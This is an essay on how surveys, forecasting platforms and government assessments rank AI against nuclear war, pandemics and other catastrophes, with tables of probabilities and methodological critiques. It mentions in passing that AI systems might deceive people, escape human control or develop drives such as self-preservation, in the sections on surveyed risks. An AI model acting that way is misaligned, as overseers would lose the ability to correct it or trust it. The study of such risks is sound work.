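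The event a survey asks about can affect the estimate as much as the risk it covers. Williams and colleagues converted several older nuclear surveys into yearly figures. The median answer from 79 security experts in 2005 was equivalent to a 2.2% chance a year of a nuclear attack. Answers from 11 experts in 1997 implied 0.68% a year for the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Answers from the 2022 tournament's nuclear experts implied about 0.11% a year for the death of a tenth of humanity, a twentieth of the 2005 figure. If a ranking used the 2005 figure for nuclear war and an extinction survey for AI, much of the gap between them would come from defining the events differently.

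It is easy to make mistakes when copying figures from one study to another. Williams and colleagues write that a 2015 survey gave a 5% chance, over 25 years, of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, but their table lists the survey's figure as 6.8% by 2030. The yearly risk is about 0.2% based on the text and more than twice that, 0.45%, based on the table.

### A pandemic designed with AI's help

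Even if separate surveys use the same dates and death tolls, together they may count the same disaster more than once. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, an AI specialist may count the resulting pandemic as an AI catastrophe, while a biologist counts it as a biological one.

Suppose four catastrophes are possible over the next 20 years, and at most one of them will happen. There is a 3% chance of a pandemic designed with AI's help, a 2% chance of some other AI catastrophe, a 2% chance of a human-made pandemic designed without AI, and a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The total chance of a catastrophe is therefore 11%.

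| Where the AI-assisted pandemic counts | AI | Biology | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| Under biology | 2% | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| Under both | 5% | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| Under neither | 2% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

AI ranks highest in the first row, biology in the second and nuclear war in the last, even though the underlying risks are the same in every row. Counting the pandemic under both AI and biology also overstates the total by three percentage points. Combining the surveys described above risks this double counting, because the biological forecasts included epidemics that AI helped to cause, and an AI researcher could reasonably include them under "future AI advances". The pandemic could also be left out of both categories if an AI survey covered only systems that escape human control and a biological survey told respondents to ignore AI.

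This problem also arises within a single forecaster's table. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of several possible precursors of existential risk. Its forecasters noted that one category overlapped with AI and that they weren't sure whether wars caused by AI belonged in that category.

One way to avoid double counting is to attribute to AI only the risk it adds. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, if it enabled many more science graduates to make a virus such as influenza and helped them plan an attack. Of that 1.0%, 0.85 percentage points would count as AI risk and 0.15 as biological risk.

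However, the method can attribute the same increase to several causes. If the attacker also needs DNA from a mail-order company, removing either the AI or the DNA would prevent the attack, so the method would attribute the full 0.85 points to each.

People choosing policies may find it more useful to know what would reduce a risk than how it is categorized. The biological experts estimated that the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Screening DNA orders is a biological measure, but it would also reduce a danger that a ranking might list under AI.

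The latest expert panel shows how much assumptions about AI progress can affect AI's rank. In May and June 2026, forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 15% from any cause and 10% directly from AI. If AI remained only a capable assistant, the median estimate for AI was 2%.

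The institute calculated AI's share of the total separately for each expert, which avoids dividing one group's median by another's. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. But the experts disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought dangers such as nuclear war would remain substantial on their own. Experts who agreed about every possible disaster could therefore still give AI very different shares.

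### Asking about the catastrophe first and the cause second

Metaculus splits the forecast into stages. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks for the chance of a decrease that large within any period of five years or less. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* then asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI, with separate questions for other causes. Further questions ask whether a catastrophe of each kind would reduce the population by at least 95%.

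In August 2025, forecasters put the chance of any catastrophe at 35%. Multiplying that by each cause's share gives a rough estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from that cause. The AI share below is from June 2026, and the other figures are from 2025.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Chance that it kills 95% | Chance of near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 25% | 8.8% | 22% | 1.9% |
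| Biotechnology | 23% | 8.1% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 7.7% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Other risks | 21% | 7.2% | 24% | 1.7% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 3.5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 0.7% | 48% | 0.3% |

This approach suits rankings because every cause shares the same deadline and death toll. Forecasters disagree widely about the 35%, with a range of 10% to 60% shown beside it, but any error in that number changes all the rows by the same factor, so the order and ratios stay the same.

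The top of the ranking is still very close. Metaculus forecasters put nuclear war only three percentage points below AI, with biotechnology between them. AI's lead is much larger for near-extinction, because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill nearly everyone. AI's share on Metaculus was 41% in July 2023 and 28% in late 2025, so it moved by as much in about half a year as the gap between AI and nuclear war.

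As in 2023, the shares add up to more than 100%, this time about 112%. Different people still answer each question, from 468 forecasters for AI to only 33 for the "other risks" category in *Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2021). More than one catastrophe could also happen before 2100. A single question about the first catastrophe, with shares that had to total 100%, would solve both problems. It would still need a rule for the AI-assisted pandemic, because the present wording, "an artificial intelligence failure-mode", seems to leave out a system that works as a terrorist wants.

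Forecasts from the same site can also produce very different ratios. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, lists forecasts from September 2023 that gave more weight to people with better records. They gave a 3.39% chance of near-extinction by 2100 from AI and 0.06% from nuclear war, a ratio of about 56. The table above uses later forecasts without that weighting, and the ratio there is about five. AI ranks above nuclear war in both sets of forecasts, but the ratios differ more than tenfold.

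That post also puts the total chance of near-extinction at about 1.9%, which must be a mistake because it gives 3.39% for AI alone. The total seems to be left over from an earlier version of the forecasts, an easy error to make when assembling such figures.

### Forecasts that can't pay out

Metaculus gives points for accuracy, but nobody can collect them after human extinction. One user suggested, half in jest, that the best strategy was therefore to forecast the lowest possible chance of extinction, because this earns the most points if humanity survives and the score won't matter otherwise.

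A commenter on the post replied that users have little to gain by doing this. The commenter multiplied a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that the user will be alive and a 15% chance that they will still care, which gives roughly one in 10,000. Few people would distort a forecast for such a small reward, but the reward also gives them little reason to spend an afternoon thinking about the question, so the forecasts depend on people's interest and honesty.

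Scoring creates a subtler problem for the questions about causes. Forecasts can be scored only if someone survives, so forecasters have a slight incentive to understate causes that might leave no survivors. Suppose that AI would cause 25 of 100 possible catastrophes, and that five of those 25 would leave no survivors, while the other 75 catastrophes all would. Only 95 of the catastrophes could produce a score, and AI would cause 20 of them, or 21%. A forecaster trying to maximise their score should therefore answer 21%, although the true share is 25%.

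### Which AI experts answer

The choice of respondents can change an AI risk estimate even more than the choice of question. The 2023 survey of AI researchers invited people who had published in six leading venues, and 15% of those contacted took part. If researchers who fear AI were more willing to answer, the 5% median would be too high.

AI Impacts gives good reasons to think this effect was small. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. Researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People with a special interest in the danger therefore can't explain the result, though the matching median is not reassuring, since these researchers had barely considered the subject.

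Who took part had a larger effect in a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes. Three-quarters of its participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI described its group's views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety. A ranking that took its AI figure from this group would look much more alarming than one that used the AI Impacts survey, even though the two surveys asked nearly the same question.

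Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied what separates these groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major AI conference, and 111 replied. Their answers clustered into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

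Participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly towards agreement, but only about 9% of participants were safety researchers. An equal mix of safety researchers and academics would have averaged 2.4, towards disagreement. The choice of whom to invite can therefore determine whether "AI experts" appear to agree or disagree with such a statement.

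The least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field suggests that teaching these ideas more clearly would help, but the survey can't show that unfamiliarity makes people less worried, because people who think the danger is remote have little reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning methods. Only about ten of them took part, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the contrast between professions is suggestive at best.

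The surveys of other risks also have selection problems. Williams and colleagues had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the possible nuclear wars would take place. The biology experts included people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, who may take that combination of dangers more seriously than most biologists do.

### Ranking the risks within AI

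A single figure for AI also covers many different dangers. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 of these dangers over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see other people's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

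The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In the scenario where organisations took no further measures against AI risks, two risks had the highest average severity, at 3.49 each: dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and competition between developers. Weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power and false information made up the rest of the top five.

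The order of the risks depends on the measure. Dangerous capabilities and competition tied on average severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competition 16.6%. When they assumed that people would take practical precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those five included environmental harm, as well as inequality and unemployment, but no longer included competition or false information. The experts also rated their overall concern about each risk separately. Concern may not follow severity, because someone may worry more about a moderate harm that is already happening than about a worse one that may never happen.

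These risks overlap as well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition is more a cause of accidents and misuse than a separate kind of disaster. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six had more than 5%, so the chances add up to more than 200%, which is not a useful estimate of the total risk from AI.

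These numbers also can't be ranked against forecasts for nuclear war, because the thresholds for catastrophe differ. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at about 800 times as many deaths and had no alternative based on money.

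In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would happen by 2031. This implies a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi study used the same financial threshold but required more than a million deaths instead of 50. Yet its experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030. Some of the difference may come from intangible harms, and some from one study using averages and the other medians. But a reader who took the AI figure from the Delphi study would judge the decade much more dangerous than one who took it from the panel.

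### Averaging widely scattered estimates

Combining more experts' answers doesn't necessarily help when the answers are very far apart. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest answer, 0.02%, was 4 million times the lowest, 0.000000005%. The highest answer alone raises the average to at least 0.0025%, or 500,000 times the lowest, so the average would mostly reflect one person's opinion.

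Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that this is a general problem with asking experts for single best guesses. In data collected over several decades, the errors had fat tails, as war deaths do. The average of such guesses may never stabilize, because sooner or later another expert gives an answer extreme enough to move it more than all the earlier ones did. In these cases, adding experts or choosing a more diverse panel made the results worse.

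This probably applies less to large surveys about probabilities, since nobody can answer more than 100%. The average for extinction or disempowerment from AI changed little, from 15.7% among 149 researchers in 2022 to 16.2% among 1,321 in 2023. Small panels are more vulnerable. With seven biorisk experts, as in the 2022 tournament, a single answer of 50% adds about seven percentage points to the average. Taking the median protects against this.

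Cooke recommends asking each expert for the probabilities of a range of outcomes, then combining the answers and giving more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. An expert might state the chance that nuclear war will kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, at least 10 million, at least a tenth of humanity, and everyone. If specialists in AI and biology gave the same estimates for their own fields, a reader could compare all three risks at each death toll without borrowing figures from another study. Researchers could test experts on smaller epidemics and wars, but they would have no record of AI catastrophes to use in testing the AI specialists.

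## How official bodies compare AI with other catastrophic risks

Governments compare hazards when they plan for emergencies, but rarely by asking experts for probabilities. Three prominent assessments from 2024 to 2026 cover AI along with pandemics, war and natural disasters. One is American and one is British. The third, from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, is the only one that ranks AI.

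### RAND's assessment for the US government

The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 and codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It must also estimate the likelihood and consequences of the most worrying individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

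It is odd that the total has no such exception, because if AI is too uncertain for a credible estimate, so is any total that includes it.

The department asked RAND, an American research organisation, to prepare the first assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published research on six hazards. The act refers to "emerging technologies" without naming AI. The RAND team took the phrase to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

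| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, less on their global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Strong for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
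| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones or laboratory accidents |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Over the act's 30 years, the first two rows imply a chance of about 0.0003% for the large asteroid or comet and 0.2% for a supereruption (an eruption at least 100 times the size of Mount Pinatubo's in 1991). The supereruption is therefore nearly 700 times as likely. But these are the chances of the event, not of a particular death toll. Humanity survived the most recent supereruption, in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a hazard would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction, so even the best-documented hazards come without a probability of extinction.

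The RAND team gives two main reasons for not comparing the hazards by probability. First, the evidence on several hazards is too thin to support estimates, and the team doubts that structured surveys of experts would help with risks as new as AI. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing their probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The team instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what harm would follow, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. Readers can use the answers to find where to intervene, even if they can't tell how likely the catastrophe is.

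This approach suits AI in some ways. Besides deaths, the team looked at harm to ecosystems, to economies and governments, and to human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. If people survived but lost control to AI, the harm to their capabilities would count as a catastrophe, though it would not appear in a comparison of death tolls.

Willis and colleagues also treat AI differently from asteroids and volcanoes because people create the danger while pursuing something useful. They would subtract AI's benefits from its harms to find the "net risk", but an asteroid has no benefits to subtract. People's safety decisions can also change the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, whereas there is no credible way to prevent a supereruption. But emergency planning is harder for AI. The team lists ways to improve response and recovery for the other five hazards, such as stockpiling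 food before a nuclear war, but writes "not applicable" for AI because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

The team points out that low confidence doesn't mean low probability. A government could easily forget this when setting priorities, because the team recommends planning for hazards with adequate evidence and researching the rest to reduce uncertainty. A government that followed only this advice would prepare first for the hazards it understood best, even if AI were more dangerous. The team also recommends planning for uncertainties that research can't resolve, but it gives no probabilities, so a government can't use its advice to decide how much of the budget to spend on that planning.

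### How a likelihood–impact matrix can reverse an order

Many governments compare risks on a grid called a likelihood–impact matrix. Each column covers a range of probabilities and each row a level of harm, so the worst risks appear in the top right corner. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows how Britain does this for the 95 risks in its register, whose latest edition came out in July 2026.

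The British matrix has five columns for likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. It has five rows for severity, from minor to catastrophic. A risk's row depends on its most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services.

Such broad bands can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a government uses the British likelihood bands and gives an impact score of 4 to any disaster that kills between 201 and 1,000 people.

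| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 4% | 900 | 36 | 3 | 4 |
| Factory explosion | 6% | 300 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

The explosion has the same impact score as the dam failure and a higher likelihood score, so any sensible reading of the matrix ranks it first. Yet the dam failure has twice the expected deaths. The ranking is wrong because the 5% boundary puts two similar probabilities in different likelihood bands, while a single impact band covers a threefold difference in deaths. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices are especially prone to such errors when the likelier risks tend to do less harm. Disasters usually follow this pattern, since small floods and epidemics are more common than large ones.

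The top row is a particular problem for catastrophic risks because it has no upper limit. In the 2026 register, a pandemic that causes symptoms in up to half the population is in the same cell as a failure of the water supply. A nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies is in the same cell as heatwaves and three kinds of flooding.

Extinction risks would be even harder to tell apart. The superforecasters' figures for extinction by 2030 are 0.001% for nuclear weapons and 0.0001% for AI. Both are far below 0.2%, so both risks would go in the cell for the least likely catastrophes. But the register doesn't include such events, because it uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

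The matrix also mixes two time spans. The government estimates the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of deliberate attacks over only two, because malicious threats change faster. If an accident and an attack each had a 2% chance of happening per year, the accident would have a 9.6% chance over five years and the attack a 4% chance over two, so the accident would go one column further right. If the government added AI disasters to the matrix, a system escaping control by accident could look more likely than a terrorist misusing AI only because its chance was estimated over a longer period.

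### Why AI is not on the British matrix

The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government's risk matrix covers only "acute" risks, distinct events that need an emergency response, so AI's absence from it doesn't mean officials think AI is less dangerous than a flood. Climate change is missing too, although the matrix includes the heatwaves and floods it makes worse. Officials likewise consider how AI could contribute to acute risks such as cyber attacks.

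The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers AI and 25 other risks. Officials judged that standard assessments of probability and impact work less well for such lasting, widespread risks. They used published evidence, workshops about possible futures and maps of how the risks affect one another. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons. It has no score for likelihood or impact and doesn't mention human extinction.

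The chronic label fits job losses and disinformation, which could do harm over many years, but it fits a sudden loss of control over an AI system poorly. The government defines an acute risk as a distinct event needing an emergency response, and a sudden loss of control would be one. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer in February 2026 that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it too. That analysis gives AI no score, so the public can't compare the chance of losing control of an AI system with the register's 5–25% for a pandemic.

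### The World Economic Forum's three lists

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other fields. The survey covered 33 risks, from inflation to the collapse of ecosystems. Respondents first picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a "material crisis on a global scale" in 2026. They then judged how severe each risk would be over the next two years and over the next ten. The Forum ranked the risks separately for each period.

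| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade wars | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Armed conflict involving states | 2 | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13 | 24 | 3 |

AI ranked 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list, the largest rise of any risk. The Forum suggests that respondents either saw the dangers of AI as fairly distant or counted them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with AI's eighth place for 2026, because a distant danger should rank even lower for the current year than for the next two.

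The difference between the questions probably explains much of this. Only 4% of respondents, roughly 50 people, picked AI as the most likely cause of a crisis in 2026, but that was enough for eighth place because most risks got very few votes. All respondents gave their opinion of AI in the severity questions, so a small group of very worried people had less influence on its rank there.

A large change in rank can also come from a small change in scores. If the 33 average scores were spread evenly over one and a half points on a rating scale, neighbouring risks would be less than 0.05 points apart. A risk can fall in rank because the scores of other risks rise. The gap of 25 places therefore doesn't show how much more severe respondents expect AI's effects to become, though the Forum reports that AI had one of the largest increases in severity score.

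On the ten-year list, AI ranks above armed conflict and "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", neither of which made the overall top ten. In the YouGov polls, the public put nuclear war far ahead of AI. But those polls were about human extinction, while the Forum asked about severity in general, so an expert could put AI fifth because of job losses or its effect on politics. The Forum's list also has no separate entry for nuclear war, so respondents could have expressed their worry about it under either weapons or armed conflict, which the ranking doesn't combine.

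The same respondents were more optimistic about technological risks than about other kinds. For technological risks as a whole, 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable, and 18% expected the same of the next decade. Respondents could therefore rank AI fifth and still be fairly hopeful about technology overall.

### Ranking hazards after reading and discussion

Respondents to a survey like the Forum's judge dozens of risks from what they already know. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a slower procedure, partly in response to a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had found that officials too often considered environmental risks in isolation and reacted to political perceptions of them.

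Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, set out the procedure. Researchers choose a set of hazards, usually between 6 and 14 because people find longer lists confusing. They then write a summary of each one in a standard format, covering matters such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event, and how well scientists understand the danger. In the version later used for national hazards, a session had five steps:

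1. Each participant reads the summaries and ranks the hazards alone.
2. Participants rank the qualities by importance, and the researchers use these answers to calculate another ranking of the hazards for each person.
3. Participants compare the two rankings, think about why they differ, and revise their own.
4. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on a ranking.
5. Each participant writes a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

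We can check the reliability of a person's risk ranking by comparing it with one calculated from what they say matters to them. If someone says that deaths matter most but ranks a rarely fatal hazard first, they should reconsider one of the two answers. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at an imaginary school. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, for both individuals and groups. They agreed less for a set of high-variance risks, and participants also disagreed more with one another about those risks.

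Researchers measure how much people's rankings agree by averaging the correlation between every pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order. Agreement rose in each of the following studies.

| Participants and hazards | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk managers, dangers at a school (2001) | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Health and environmental risks (2004) | 0.39 | 0.87 |
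| Risks in the United Arab Emirates (2010) | 0.17 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Risks in China (2011) | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| American public, national hazards: group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| American public, national hazards: group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| American public, national hazards: group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The increase in group 2 was small enough to be due to chance. The three American groups, 26 people in total, met in autumn 2012 and spent five to six hours ranking ten hazards. They worked from four-page summaries, for which researchers had consulted more than 400 technical publications. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) describes the assessment behind these summaries. Henry Willis later led RAND's study of the six global hazards, which relied on a literature review instead of this procedure.

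On average, participants ranked pandemic influenza first, then hurricanes and earthquakes, with cyber attacks last. They were more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism, although terrorism accounted for four of the six main dangers in a strategic review by the Department of Homeland Security.

People may agree more after a discussion because they have learned something or because they want to fit in. Participants said they felt free to disagree, rating this 5.2 out of 6. But their final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first rankings, so some conformity is possible. Agreement between groups that never met is better evidence. The correlations between the three groups' rankings, calculated from the published orders, range from 0.78 to 0.88.

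Most of the remaining disagreement came from one hazard, a terrorist attack with a nuclear bomb. One group ranked it first, another third and the last sixth. Excluding it raises the correlations between the groups to 0.88–0.95. Some participants thought such an attack unlikely because terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, while others expected terrorists to get one eventually as weapons spread and improved. Participants couldn't resolve this disagreement from the summaries, because the estimated consequences ranged more widely for this hazard than for any of the other nine.

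Recent events and local hazards didn't seem to distort the rankings. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second sessions, but the later groups were not measurably more concerned about hurricanes. Participants in California were also not significantly more concerned about earthquakes than those in Pittsburgh, where the danger is much lower. But the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

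*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the deliberative method for ranking risks with a nationally representative survey and found evidence that the method works as intended. The Department of Homeland Security has used a version of it to rank dangers that cross the country's borders, including terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, which describes that project, notes that the ranking does not show how great each risk is or how many times greater one is than another.

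### Writing a summary sheet for AI

A group could rank all six of RAND's hazards in one session, since the method can handle that many. The hard part would be writing the page on AI. The writer can look up the average number of deaths per year from hurricanes, but has to choose whose forecast to use for AI, and that choice affects how AI compares with the other hazards.

For example, the table converts the 2022 tournament's forecasts into average deaths per year until 2100, counting extinction as 8 billion deaths and any lesser catastrophe as 800 million, the minimum under the tournament's definition. The figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

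| Forecasts used in the summaries | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.6 million | 0.5 million | 1.2 |
| Specialists in each risk | 4.2 million | 1.4 million | 3.0 |

AI comes first in both rows, but its lead among superforecasters is so small that a slightly higher toll for the typical nuclear war would reverse the order. A careful author would print both sets of figures and note that people disagree about them. Participants would then have a wide range of estimates and no past cases, like those who read about nuclear terrorism, and they would probably disagree about AI as much as the three groups did about the bomb.

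More discussion among AI experts would probably do little to bring them closer to agreement. The method raised agreement most clearly among people who started with little knowledge and learned from the same pages. In the 2023 debate, the AI sceptics and the concerned participants already had firm views, and two months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between them.

The method is more promising for members of the public, because it could give them more to base their rankings on than a film or a headline. But they might agree closely only because they had all trusted the same author. Researchers could test this by having sceptics write one summary of AI and concerned researchers write another, then giving each version to half of the groups at random. The summaries of nuclear war, pandemics and the other hazards would stay the same. If AI ranked first with one version and fifth with the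 other, its rank would mostly reflect who had written the summary, whereas the same rank with both would mean that the dispute between the authors had little effect.
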